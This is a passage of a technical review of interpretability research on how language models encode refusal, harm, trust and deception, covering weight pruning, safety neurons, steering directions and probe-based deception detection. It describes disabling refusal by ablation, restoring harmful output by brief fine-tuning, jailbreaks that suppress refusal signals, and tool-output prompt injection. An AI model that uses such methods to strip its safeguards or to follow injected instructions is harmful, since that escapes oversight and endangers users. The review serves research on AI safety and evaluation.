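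| Latest training stage | Reduction with refusal intact | Reduction with refusal disabled |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 47% | |
| Mid-training | 55% | |
| Long documents | 78% | |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82% | 39% |
| Preference training | 98% | 94% |
| Reinforcement learning | 99% | 96% |

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to imitate example replies, and preference training teaches it to favour the better of two replies. After supervised fine-tuning, most of the benefit of pruning disappears when refusal is disabled, which suggests that pruning had mainly made the model refuse more. After preference training, pruning also impairs the model's ability to write harmful text.

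A ten-point allowance is generous for a model family that answers fewer than half of the trivia questions correctly to begin with. With a five-point allowance and refusal disabled, the reductions were 83% after preference training and 73% after reinforcement learning, both still far above the 39% for supervised fine-tuning.

The researchers infer that alignment training first adds a refusal mechanism and later compresses harmful generation into fewer separable weights. Mistral 7B Instruct fits this account. Its developers trained it to follow instructions but gave it no explicit safety training. With refusal disabled, the reduction was only 40% at the ten-point allowance.

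But each OLMo checkpoint has also had more training of every kind than the one before, and no experiment has yet varied safety training alone. Model size also matters. Among Qwen2.5 models, harmful generation could not be separated from general ability at 1.5 billion parameters. It could be separated at 7 billion, but with a considerable loss of general ability, and was easiest to separate at 14 and 32 billion.

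Different alignment training can also make safety behavior less concentrated. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that makes ablating apparent safety neurons much more damaging to performance on harmless tasks, which suggests that these neurons are now used for both safety and harmless tasks. Concentration may therefore result from common training methods rather than from the concept of harm itself.

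### Writing harmful text and recognizing harm

The pruned models could still recognize harm, but less well than before. They refused almost every request to explain why something was harmful, so the researchers wrote the start of the reply to test what ability was left. With the reply started this way, Llama 3.1 8B still labelled nearly every harmful request as harmful, but it also mislabelled 32% of harmless requests, up from 2% before pruning. The score for its explanations of harm fell from 4.6 to 4.2 on a five-point scale, and the score for Qwen2.5 14B fell from 5.0 to 3.9.

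Harm recognition may not be concentrated in some models. In Qwen2.5 14B, the team could remove the ability to detect harm with little loss of trivia accuracy, although the average on reasoning benchmarks fell from 66% to 51%. They found no set of weights that would do this in Llama, where harm detection, trivia accuracy and coherence all declined together. This suggests that recognizing harm uses the same weights as general language understanding.

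Evidence from activations supports the same conclusion. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) trained a probe to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged after fine-tuning had weakened the models' refusals. The probe's score is the probability that it ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. Scores stayed between 0.75 and 0.995 across 72 combinations of model and training. Probes on three models without alignment training scored 0.91 to 0.94, compared with 0.95 to 0.98 for their aligned versions.

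Most of the information that separates harmful from harmless prompts therefore seems to come from pretraining. Some of it is superficial, since a classifier that only counted words reached about 0.84. If alignment training concentrates anything, it is more likely to be the model's response to harmful prompts than its representation of harm.

### Limits of the pruning result

The weights that Orgad and colleagues pruned are necessary but not sufficient for harmful output, and they are widely scattered. To measure the scatter, the team repeated the pruning within runs of consecutive layers and looked for the shortest run that had nearly the same effect as pruning across the whole model.

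For refusal, five to seven consecutive layers were enough, or 11% to 16% of each model. For harmful generation in Llama, the shortest successful run was 16 of the 32 layers. None of the eight-layer runs tested within those 16 layers brought the score below 0.61, close to the unpruned model's 0.67. In the two Qwen models, even half the layers were not enough.

Pruning also leaves much of the underlying knowledge intact. Brief fine-tuning on harmful examples largely restored harmful output, though some of the recovered replies looked like harmful answers but lacked substance. When the researchers asked one pruned and fine-tuned model for a tool that writes fake business reviews, it gave only a name and a one-sentence description, while the unpruned model produced a full specification. A second language model, which rated how useful the replies would be to a malicious user, also gave the pruned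 models lower scores.

The side effects were largest on harmless topics close to harmful ones. Llama's refusal rate on ordinary questions about personal finance rose from 2% to 70%. The Qwen models refused at most 1.4% of these questions after pruning, but they began many answers with an apology. These effects barely showed up on general benchmarks, so whether there is "limited loss elsewhere" depends on which tasks are tested.

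### Safety neurons

An older group of studies looks for the neurons behind safe behaviour rather than the weights behind harmful text. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared three models before and after safety training. They ranked neurons by how much their activations differed between the two versions on the same text. Then they ran the earlier version and, at every token, replaced the activations of the top 20,000 neurons (2.9% to 5.7% of the total) with those from the safety-trained version.

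According to the abstract, this restored 90% of safety performance, which seems to be a ratio of the two versions' safety scores. By this report's calculation from the published scores, it closed 81% of the gap between the versions for Gemma, 97% for Mistral and slightly over 100% for Llama 2. Replacing 20,000 random neurons, spread over the layers in the same way, had no effect.

The design may exaggerate how self-contained these neurons are. The safety training could only rescale activations in the MLP layers, so its effects had to begin there. The replacement values came from a complete run of the safety-trained model, so they also reflect the effects of all its other components.

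The neurons also affected helpfulness. About 15,000 neurons ranked near the top for both safety training and helpfulness training. When Chen and colleagues gave these neurons the activation values from a model trained for helpfulness, the safety-trained model became more helpful and less safe. The same neurons carried both behaviours through different patterns of activity, so the code is distributed, even though it uses a small share of the model's neurons.

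Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights, rather than activations, from a safety-trained model into its counterpart without safety training. They tested 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered. Copying all the MLP weights produced 61 refusals, while copying all the attention weights produced 8.

MLP weights make up most of the model, however, and the most effective block of four layers produced only 13 refusals. Copying six of the seven blocks produced 64, more than copying all seven, so the blocks' effects do not add up. Copying all the MLP weights also made the model refuse 33 of 100 harmless prompts the researchers had selected to study excessive refusal. Some parts of this model contribute more to refusal than others, but no small part accounts for it alone.

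*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports much smaller numbers for ten vision-language models, which accept images as well as text. The researchers looked for neurons whose activity predicted refusal, and then checked that setting this activity to its average on safe requests reduced refusal. To limit false positives, they compared each candidate with 300 control neurons.

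They ran the search in three rounds, holding the neurons found in earlier rounds at their safe averages. Repeating the search matters because a network can compensate for a lost component. In the toy network, for example, either unit A or unit D alone was enough to trigger refusal. In Qwen2.5-VL 7B, the three rounds found 76, 22 and 7 neurons. Across the ten models, the first round found only 38% to 78% of the final set.

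The final sets contained 48 to 130 neurons per model. Ablating them lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points on new prompts from the same collections, and by 2 to 21 points on a different collection. On a third set, which paired direct harmful requests with various images, the rate fell by 8 to 87 points. General knowledge scores changed by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested. So ablating about a hundred neurons noticeably reduces refusal, but in several models most refusals remain.

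Some of the neurons may affect only how a model words its refusals. Li and colleagues measured refusals both by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and by having another language model judge whether the reply declined to help. If ablation removed the decision to refuse, both rates should fall by similar amounts. In Qwen3.5 9B, on one collection of harmful requests, the drop in the judged rate was only 9% as large as the drop in the stock-phrase rate, because the model mostly kept refusing in other words.

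The result also depended on the prompts. For Gemma 4 31B, the same ratio was 0.09 on one collection of prompts and 0.97 on another. The researchers counted eight of the ten models as showing some effect on the decision itself.

The researchers did not find the same concentration for harmful images. When they paired a neutral question with a harmful picture, the same search found between zero and nine neurons per model, and ablating them had no consistent effect on new images. They note that visual safety could still exist in a more diffuse form. *Targeted Interpretable Safety Neuron Enhancement for Multilingual Vision-Language Large Models* (2026) supports the narrower claim about specialization. Masking the safety neurons it identified reduced safety far more than masking random ones, with little loss of general ability.

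### Why the percentages cannot be compared

Reports of this research often quote the shares as if they measured one thing with increasing precision. They do not, as the table shows.

| Study | What it counted | Share | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | MLP neurons | about 5% | Copy activations from a safety-trained model | Most of the safety gain returns |
| Li and colleagues | Individual channels in MLP and attention layers | about 0.01% | Set to the average on safe requests | Fewer refusals |
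| Orgad and colleagues | Single weights | 0.0005% to 0.001% | Set to zero | Less harmful text, more refusals |

The same set of weights could be a tiny or a substantial share of a model, depending on whether one counts the weights or the neurons they affect. In Llama 3.1 8B, each neuron has 12,288 weights of its own: 4,096 in each of two input projections and 4,096 in its output vector. A set of the reported size, 40,000 to 80,000 weights, would fill only three to seven neurons. But if all the weights were in MLP layers and each belonged to a different neuron, they would affect 9% to 17% of the model's neurons.

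Li and colleagues also use "neuron" more broadly than usual. They count the two input branches of an MLP neuron separately and include coordinates of the attention output, which gives them roughly a million candidates per model.

The interventions also test different things. Restoring a behaviour with copied activations shows what is sufficient for it when the rest of the network is working, while ablation shows what the behaviour depends on. The effects differ even between the two ablation studies, where removing one set makes a model refuse less and removing the other makes it refuse more.

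Finally, each share depends on where the researchers chose to stop. Chen and colleagues stopped at 20,000 neurons because safety had mostly recovered by then, and Li and colleagues tested at most 500 candidates in each round. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), which applies similar pruning to models' tendency to agree with their users, uses 1,000 weights for every targeted intervention. Such counts show that a set of that size has an effect, but a smaller set might have worked nearly as well, and weights outside it may also matter.

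## The view that a concept is one direction spread over many neurons

The studies of safety neurons and safety weights count individual neurons and weights, which are units defined by the model's architecture. Many interpretability researchers doubt that concepts correspond to these units. They treat a concept as a direction in activation space, and a single direction can depend on small contributions from thousands of neurons.

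Each neuron *u* adds *n*ᵤ*w*ᵤ to the residual stream, so an MLP block changes the strength of a concept with direction *d* by

Σ *n*ᵤ(*w*ᵤ · *d*)

Suppose three neurons have activations of 2, 1 and 0.5, and their output vectors have dot products of 0.3, −0.1 and 0.8 with the harm direction. Together they add 0.6 − 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.9 to the strength of harm. In Llama 3.1 8B the sum has 14,336 terms per layer, and we can't tell from the harm direction alone whether it comes from a handful of large terms or thousands of small ones.

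### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent concepts as directions. The best-known early evidence for it came from vectors for single words. In 2013, researchers found that the difference between the vectors for "king" and "queen" was close to the difference between those for "man" and "woman", so adding one fixed vector could turn a male word into its female counterpart.

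How well such regularities hold depends heavily on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that one popular set of word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in an early benchmark but under 30% in a larger one.

The strong version of the hypothesis, that all concepts are directions, seems to be false. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, which no single direction can capture. The weak version holds only that some concepts are directions. Lee and colleagues object that this is very hard to falsify, because showing that one concept is not a direction provides no evidence about the next. They argue that such a claim is well defined only for a particular model, location, dataset and definition of the concept.

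How researchers define a concept can greatly affect how accurately a probe detects it. In one study from the survey, researchers trained a small model on records of the board game Othello and used linear probes to read the board from its activations. Probes for black and white pieces reached only 62% to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. A researcher who had tried only the black and white labels might have concluded that the model has no linear representation of the board.

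### Superposition

Superposition, in which concepts have overlapping directions, works only as long as the interference between them stays small.

Three concepts can share a plane if their directions point 120 degrees apart. When one is active at strength 1, the projection onto its direction is 1, and the projection onto each of the others is −0.5. When two are active at strength 1, the projection onto each of their directions is 0.5, and the projection onto the third is −1. In both cases, the active concepts are the ones with positive projections. But when all three are active at strength 1, the vectors cancel and every projection is 0, as if no concept were active. Superposition therefore relies on few concepts being active at once.

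A large model has much more room. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. If 50 other concepts are active at strength 1, their combined interference is roughly √50 × 0.016 = 0.11, which is small compared with the concept's own strength. With 4,000 active, the interference would be about as large as that strength.

A probe can also correct for overlap between concepts. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the vector that represents a concept from the vector used to detect it. Suppose "cat" is (1, 0) and "happy" is (0.6, 0.8). Projecting a happy scene with no cat onto the cat vector gives 0.6, a false alarm. The probe (1, −0.75) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". So the best direction for detecting harm may differ from the one the model uses to represent it, and two papers can report different harm directions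 for the same model without contradicting each other.

Overlap also makes directions harder to find. Researchers usually estimate a direction by taking the average activations on one set of text and subtracting the average on another. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that the result may include other concepts that differ between the two sets, even if the target concept is linear.

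### How the choice of axes changes the count

Suppose a layer has two coordinates, harm lies along (1, 0), and the next layer reads harm with the weights (1, 0). If we rotate both the activations and the weights by 45 degrees, the harm direction and the weights both become (0.707, 0.707). The next layer still computes 1, because 0.707² + 0.707² = 1. The two networks behave identically, even though harm uses one coordinate in the first and both coordinates equally in the second.

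For any direction in a residual stream with 4,096 coordinates, some rotation would put it on a single coordinate, and another would spread it evenly over all of them. A random direction has some weight on nearly every coordinate, so it scores as a spread-out code on sparseness indices. Finding that the concept of harm involves most coordinates would therefore not be surprising.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. If representations that differ only by a rotation count as the same, the number of coordinates that represent the concept of harm has no definite value, because a rotation can change it.

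The residual stream's axes seem largely arbitrary. Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, trained small 12-layer models that differed only in their random seed. Oskin lined up the directions that two models used to predict words, then compared their directions for concepts in earlier layers. These were 89.7 degrees apart on average, about the same as for a random orientation (91.4 degrees). Repeating the measurement within one model gave only about 20 degrees.

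Oskin also inserted fixed rotations partway through the network before training. Across 25 completed runs with 13 different rotations, the models did about as well on language benchmarks as ordinary ones. The axes are not completely arbitrary, though, because a normalization step rescales each coordinate separately. Oskin found that such rescaling could nearly undo a rotation that only swapped coordinates and flipped signs, but not one that mixed all the coordinates.

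MLP neurons are different because a nonlinear function acts on each one. For example, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees, we get (1.41, 0), which the function leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). Rotating the neurons can therefore change what the network does.

A count of neurons is therefore a property of the model, unlike a count of stream coordinates, which depends on how one rotates the stream. The neuron sum at the start of this section also stays the same under any such rotation, because *w*ᵤ and *d* rotate together. Researchers could use this sum to measure how many neurons write a given concept.

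### Truth, harm and refusal

Truth was an early test case for abstract concepts. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that true and false statements are linearly separated in language models' activations, and changed the models' outputs by intervening along the direction that separates them. Later work, included in the survey by Lee and colleagues, found directions for truthfulness and honesty in Llama 2 models of three sizes. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that removing one direction from a chat model's activations largely stops it from refusing harmful requests.

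Refusal and harm have different directions. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues found a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 between the two in Llama 2. This is weak evidence by itself, because unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular.

How low a cosine must be to suggest that two directions are unrelated depends on where one measures it. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) calculates the cosines that chance would produce in OLMo-3 7B. If activity filled all dimensions equally, two unrelated directions would have a cosine of about 0.012. Random directions that match the model's real activity often have higher cosines, and the top 5% are above 0.07. At the token just before the reply, activity occupies the equivalent of only about 15 dimensions, and the top 5% are above 0.41.

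The better evidence comes from steering, which means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations. Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm, and only adding the harmfulness direction reliably changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly". But "No" is also a typical way to refuse, so getting "No" after adding the refusal direction doesn't by itself show that the model still judged the request harmless.

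Harmful requests are more informative. For a request about making a bomb, the correct answer is "Certainly", but pushing along the refusal direction produced "No". If that direction represented harm, pushing along it should have reinforced "Certainly", so it seems to promote words of refusal instead. In the same study, some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal while leaving the harm signal largely intact.

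One direction can still affect a separate one, since a later layer can use the first as input and write to the second. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in OLMo-3 by swapping parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests. Swapping the harm direction affected refusal. Swapping a wider set of moral directions had little further effect on refusal but a considerable further effect on the model's moral judgments. Removing the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero and barely changed the moral judgment score (0.75 to 0.73).

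This seems to vary between models. In Llama 3.1 8B, refusal appeared to depend on broader moral content as well. In OLMo-3, about three-quarters of the causal input to refusal came from outside the moral directions, so most of what drives refusal is still unexplained.

### Trust between two characters

Three studies from 2026 look for trust inside language models, and each defines it differently. The first, *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, tests whether an older open model, GPT-J 6B, relates trust to other concepts the way psychologists and computer scientists do.

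The researchers had GPT-4o write 100 one-line stories in which Katherine trusts her colleague Alice and 100 in which she does not. They ran the stories through GPT-J, averaged the activations over all tokens in each set, and subtracted the average for the stories without trust from the average for the stories with it. This gave a vector of 4,096 numbers at each of 28 layers, and they averaged the 28 vectors into one. They built vectors for related concepts, such as competence and honesty, in the same way.

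They set a threshold for similarity by comparing vectors for 60 emotions and attitudes with one another. About 20% of the pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.6, so they chose 0.6. They then compared the trust vector with the concepts in five human models of trust.

| Human model of trust | Average cosine with trust | Concepts above 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi | 0.73 | 8 of 10 |
| Marsh | 0.70 | 7 of 9 |
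| McAllister | 0.67 | 4 of 5 |
| McKnight | 0.66 | 5 of 6 |
| Mayer | 0.45 | 5 of 9 |

The researchers conclude that GPT-J's representation of trust is closest to Castelfranchi's model, which treats trust as a mental state based on beliefs about the other person's competence, willingness and predictability. This ranking is fragile because McKnight's model has the highest share of concepts above the threshold, and its average would rise to 0.83, the highest of the five, if benevolence (−0.14) were excluded.

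Mayer's model comes last mainly because the cosine between its risk vector and the trust vector is −0.85. This means that the two vectors lie along nearly the same line and point in opposite directions, though the researchers describe them as highly dissimilar. It would be strange if Katherine's willingness to take a risk for Alice were nearly the opposite of trusting her. Some incidental difference between the sets of stories may be responsible, and superposition makes this kind of contamination likely.

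The study doesn't show how sparsely GPT-J represents trust, because its method always reduces trust to one vector, and that vector's coordinates belong to the residual stream, where the axes are largely arbitrary. The vector is also an average over 28 layers, and it may not match the direction GPT-J uses at any of them. In Oskin's small models, concept directions turned by about 29 degrees from one layer to the next. The researchers also did not test whether the vector affects what GPT-J writes.

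### Trustworthy narratives

*Do You Trust Me?* uses 1,400 first-person accounts of consumer experiences, which readers had rated for trustworthiness on a five-point scale. The researchers converted the ratings to high or low and recorded every attention head's output at the last token in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B.

The largest differences between high-trust and low-trust accounts were in the final layers of Qwen, the middle and late layers of Mistral, and the early through late layers of Llama.

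The researchers also trained a separate probe on each head, using 80% of the accounts for training and 20% for testing. The best heads reached 66.5% accuracy in Llama, 61.8% in Qwen and 66.9% in Mistral. These scores are modest, and picking the best head inflates them. With 280 test accounts, each accuracy has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. If the labels were evenly balanced, the best of roughly 1,000 independent probes that had learned nothing would score about 60% by luck, only slightly below Qwen's best score.

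Fine-tuning the models on trustworthiness labels improved the probes at some layers without moving the signal elsewhere. Nonlinear probes did only slightly better than linear ones. The residual stream was at least as informative as the individual attention heads, so the information isn't confined to the heads.

These results don't show how many components represent trust. Probes on many heads could score similarly because the heads all read the same direction in the residual stream, or because each head holds a different part of the concept. The researchers did not remove any heads, so the results also don't show whether a model's behaviour depends on the heads where a probe can detect trust.

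### An assistant's trust in its user

The third study, *TrustMI* (Lasnier, Froger and colleagues, 2026), measures a concept more relevant to a safety team: whether an assistant trusts its user. It defines trust as acting on a claim that the assistant cannot check. The study uses 2,000 conversations, each with two possible replies. Both replies help the user, but only one relies on the unverified claim, which keeps distrust separate from refusal.

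For each of six models, they trained a vector at every layer while keeping the model's weights fixed. Adding the vectors makes the trusting reply more likely, and subtracting them makes the distrustful one more likely. Both effects appeared on new conversations in all six models.

It also carried over to AI agents. One benchmark plants malicious instructions in the output of a tool, such as an order to transfer money hidden in a list of bank transactions. Reducing trust lowered the success rate of these attacks on Qwen3.5 27B from 33.6% to 7.1%. The strongest setting also made some models worse at harmless tasks, but a setting half as strong had little effect on most of them.

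The learned vectors were nearly perpendicular to known directions for refusal and for sycophancy (excessive agreement with users). More persuasively, steering along those directions did not reproduce the effects on the safety benchmarks. This is good evidence that models have something like a linear control for trust, but weaker evidence that trust is one direction, because vectors learned by steering the user's message and vectors learned by steering the assistant's reply both worked although the two sets had little in common.

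This is the only one of the three studies that measured concentration, and it did so for layers. In Qwen3.5 9B, the researchers calculated

(Σ‖*v*ₗ‖)² / Σ‖*v*ₗ‖²

where ‖*v*ₗ‖ is the length of the vector at layer *l*. The result is an effective number of layers: it equals 1 if a single layer has all the length, and the total number of layers if all have equal shares. Without any pressure to concentrate, it was 28.5 for the vectors applied to the user's message. Adding a penalty for spreading out brought it down to 12.2 with little loss of effect. For the vectors applied to the reply, it fell from 30.5 to 8.8. A stronger penalty weakened the steering.

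The lower numbers show that intervening on a smaller group of layers is enough to control trust. The model itself may also use other layers, and a vector at a single layer could still correspond to any number of neurons.

### Neurons or learned features

Superposition gave researchers a reason to stop counting neurons. If a layer holds more concepts than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several unrelated things, much as a hippocampal cell may belong to many assemblies. An SAE is meant to recover the separate concepts. A transcoder has the same purpose, but it predicts an MLP block's output from the block's input, using a few features from a large dictionary.

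Arora and colleagues challenged the assumption that these tools give smaller counts than neurons do. When they used a common method to score each component's effect on the output, circuits made of neurons had to be somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE features. The difference disappeared when they used a more accurate method, and about 200 neurons did as well on subject-verb agreement as a similar number of SAE features.

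They also traced how Llama 3.1 8B answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method picked out 257 neurons, and they sorted 23 of them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the Texas group, the model named other states' capitals. Across 50 similar questions, adjusting just one "say a capital" neuron usually made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

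These results undermine the assumption that a concept's direction must be spread over many neurons, but they don't refute the linear representation hypothesis itself. Every neuron writes along a fixed direction, so a concept that depends on one neuron is still a direction.

Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) suggest in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that the two counts are so close because many transcoder features are copies of neurons. They counted a feature as a copy if its input and output directions both closely matched those of a single neuron. In the late layers of Gemma models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, such copies made up 6% to 37% of the dictionary but 58% to 83% of the feature activity.

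The features that are not copies are less reliable. He and colleagues' Brexit feature existed only in the larger of two dictionaries, which showed that the features found depend on dictionary size. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B, changing only the random seed, and counted the features that appeared in both transcoders in a pair.

| Features in the dictionary | Found with both seeds | Of these, copies of neurons |
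|---|---|---|
| about 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| about 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| about 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Making the dictionary about 32 times larger only roughly doubled the number of repeatable features. In the largest dictionary, about 98% of features did not reappear with the other seed. The number of harm features in such a dictionary could therefore depend on the seed as well as the model. The size of a circuit may be more stable than its contents, since Arora and colleagues found that quadrupling the dictionary size in Gemma 2 2B made little difference to how many SAE features a circuit needed.

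Learned features still have advantages for narrow concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for components that respond to particular two-word phrases. The text that most strongly activated the best transcoder feature contained the target phrase 76% of the time, while the text for the best neuron almost never did. Neurons are also much harder to interpret when they are only moderately active, and few features in early layers are copies of neurons.

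In one of their examples, Gemma 3 4B had to translate the Russian word for "red". No single neuron in the layer they examined represented red. Three neurons that also respond to other things were active together, and transcoder features that combined two to four neurons isolated the colour. The concept here is a direction spread over several neurons rather than thousands. Neither team ran this comparison for harm or trust. Alignment training might change the result for harm, and most of the transcoder results come from models without it.

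## The view that deception is spread over many directions

Some researchers doubt that a single direction can capture deception. A model can invent a fact, leave one out or agree with a mistaken user, and these acts need not produce the same internal signal. *Caught in the Act* (Boxo, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reported nearly 100 directions in some models that each helped separate deceptive from honest text.

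### Arguments for right and wrong answers

The researchers took questions on subjects such as ethics, law and marketing from MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark. They asked each model to write a short, persuasive argument for one of two answers, and told it that it could put persuasiveness ahead of accuracy. An argument for the wrong answer counted as deceptive. Another model checked that each argument defended the assigned answer and left out the alternative.

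The instructions were the same for right and wrong answers, so a probe could not succeed just by detecting an instruction to lie. This is a strength of the design that several later studies lack.

Boxo and colleagues trained probes on the last token of each argument, at every layer of six models. Four were Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, and two were DeepSeek reasoning models with 1.5 and 7 billion. Accuracy was near 50% in the early layers, peaked about two-thirds of the way through the network and then fell slightly. Peak accuracy was below 70% in the smallest models, about 80% in the 7B and 14B Qwen models, and about 90% in the 7B DeepSeek model.

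A good probe shows only that one direction works. To find out whether others work too, the researchers removed that direction and tried again.

### Iterative nullspace projection

The method they used comes from Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, who designed it to remove information such as gender from word vectors. It works as follows:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the label. Its weights form a vector *w*.
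2. Delete that direction from every activation *x*, by replacing *x* with *x* − *w*(*w* · *x*)/‖*w*‖². The probe now gives every example the same score.
3. Train a new probe on the altered activations and delete its direction as well.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than chance.

Each round removes one dimension, so each new direction is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The number of "deception directions" is the number of rounds before accuracy falls to chance. Boxo and colleagues needed about 20 rounds for the 3B Qwen model and nearly 100 for the 7B DeepSeek and 14B Qwen models.

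At face value, this is a serious problem for monitoring or removing deception through one direction, because dozens of others would carry the same information. Ravfogel and colleagues had similarly concluded that gender spans "dozens to hundreds" of directions in word vectors. But even 100 directions would be only about 2% of the 5,120 dimensions in the 14B model's residual stream.

### Why a single edit can replace a hundred

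Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved a result in *LEACE* that undermines this way of counting. They showed that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess exactly when every coordinate of the activations has zero covariance with the label, or equivalently, when all classes have the same average activation.

With two classes, the averages differ by a single vector, *δ*, the deceptive average minus the honest average. An edit that removes this one difference is enough, however large the model. Such an edit has rank one, which means that it moves every activation along the same line. Many edits would do this, and LEACE is the one that changes the activations least. For two classes, it replaces *x* with

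*x* − *δ* × [*δ*ᵀΣ⁻¹(*x* − *μ*)] / [*δ*ᵀΣ⁻¹*δ*]

where *μ* is the average of all the activations and Σ is their covariance matrix. The edit uses one vector, Σ⁻¹*δ*, to measure how deceptive an activation looks, and then subtracts along another, *δ*. Nullspace projection uses the probe's vector for both jobs, which is why it can need many rounds.

Suppose activations have two coordinates. Honest arguments average (0, 0) and deceptive ones average (2, 2), with independent, normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1 in the first coordinate and 2 in the second. The best linear probe has weights proportional to (4, 1), relying mainly on the less noisy coordinate, and is right 87% of the time. Deleting the direction (4, 1) leaves part of the difference between the averages, so a second probe still reaches 64%. Nullspace projection therefore counts two directions. Deleting (1,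 1) instead makes the averages equal, and no linear probe can then beat chance. With 100 coordinates that all have different noise levels, the same procedure could count 100 directions even though the class averages differ by one vector.

Experiments had already suggested this. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) removed the linear gender signal from word vectors with one projection along the difference between the class averages, while nullspace projection took 10 to 15 rounds. They note that a common type of probe sets its direction using only the examples nearest the boundary between the classes. When they followed their own projection with random ones, the overall effect on the word vectors matched that of nullspace projection, so many of the later rounds may do little more than delete arbitrary directions.

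The number of dimensions removed to erase a concept can vary widely between methods. Belrose and colleagues tried to erase part of speech, a label with 18 classes, from the language model BERT. Twenty rounds of nullspace projection removed 360 dimensions, and a classifier could still predict part of speech better than chance. LEACE removed 17 dimensions, one fewer than the number of classes.

The theorem gives the answer "one" for any two-class label, even one that lumps together unrelated things, so it doesn't show that deception is one direction. For example, if fabrications shift activations by (2, 0), omissions shift them by (0, 2), and there are equal numbers of each, the average lie shifts them by (1, 1). Deleting that direction leaves fabrications with an average of (1, −1), omissions with (−1, 1), and lies as a whole with (0, 0), the same as honest text. No linear probe can then separate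 lies in general from honest text, but a probe trained only on fabrications can still tell them apart from honest text.

The theorem also covers only linear classifiers. After Ravfogel and colleagues reduced a linear gender classifier's accuracy from 100% to 49%, a small nonlinear network still recovered gender 85% of the time.

### What the rounds may be counting

At least four things could keep a probe above chance for 100 rounds, and only some of them concern how a model represents deception.

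The simplest is redundancy. A network may write one signal into many coordinates with different amounts of noise, as in the example above.

The probes may also use cues that merely accompany deception. An argument for a wrong answer may be vaguer or more emphatic than one for a right answer, or may use less common words. Each of these differences could account for one or more of the directions the probes find.

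Overfitting could also make deception appear to be spread over many directions. A linear probe with 5,120 weights and an intercept can usually separate up to 5,121 training examples perfectly, whatever their labels, and deleting 100 directions barely changes that. Only accuracy on new examples is informative, and it can exceed 50% by luck when the test set is small. The obvious control is to shuffle the labels, run the same procedure and count how many rounds pass before accuracy settles at chance. Boxo and colleagues describe no such control.

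The comparison between models has a related weakness. The larger models had more dimensions and started from higher accuracy, so they would probably need more rounds even if deception took the same form in all of the models.

Finally, there may be several kinds of deception, each with its own direction. The strong version of the view depends on this explanation. But Boxo and colleagues studied only one kind, persuasive arguments for wrong answers, so their count can't show that different kinds have different directions.

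### General and specific directions

A better test compares several kinds of falsehood in the same model. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) does this with Llama 3.3 70B, using true and false statements of five types (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and several sets of lies. One set contains sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to a science question to agree with a user who claims expertise.

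They applied nullspace projection in stages. First they trained each probe on all the domains, which produced directions that worked in every domain. The best of these was 85% accurate on logical statements and 100% accurate on a set about insider trading. They deleted these general directions, then deleted directions that only some domains shared, and finally trained probes on one domain at a time. These last probes were accurate in their own domain and close to chance in the others.

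Overfitting is a poor explanation for this pattern, because an overfitted direction should also fail on new examples from its own domain. The researchers acknowledge that nullspace projection is not an ideal way to erase a concept, but they used it because it yields several perpendicular directions. The number of directions found at each stage therefore should not be read as the number the model has.

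They also used LEACE to erase one type of truth at a time, and then trained new probes on the other types. The new probes still classified their own type perfectly, but worked on only some of the others. If all types had exactly the same direction, erasing one would have erased them all. The researchers conclude that general, partly shared and specific directions coexist.

I find this the most convincing evidence for the many-directions view, though cues in the wording could also explain it. Another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote most of the statements. If it phrased one type in a distinctive way, that phrasing would also look like a direction specific to that type.

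Ying and colleagues then steered Llama 3.1 8B along the directions while it answered 1,024 factual questions. On average, the specific directions raised the log-odds of the correct answer over a wrong one by 0.05, which multiplies the odds by only about 1.05. The general direction lowered the log-odds by 0.07. The test also favoured specific directions taken from factual statements, because the general direction mixes facts with sycophancy.

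### Types of lie, depth and sparse features

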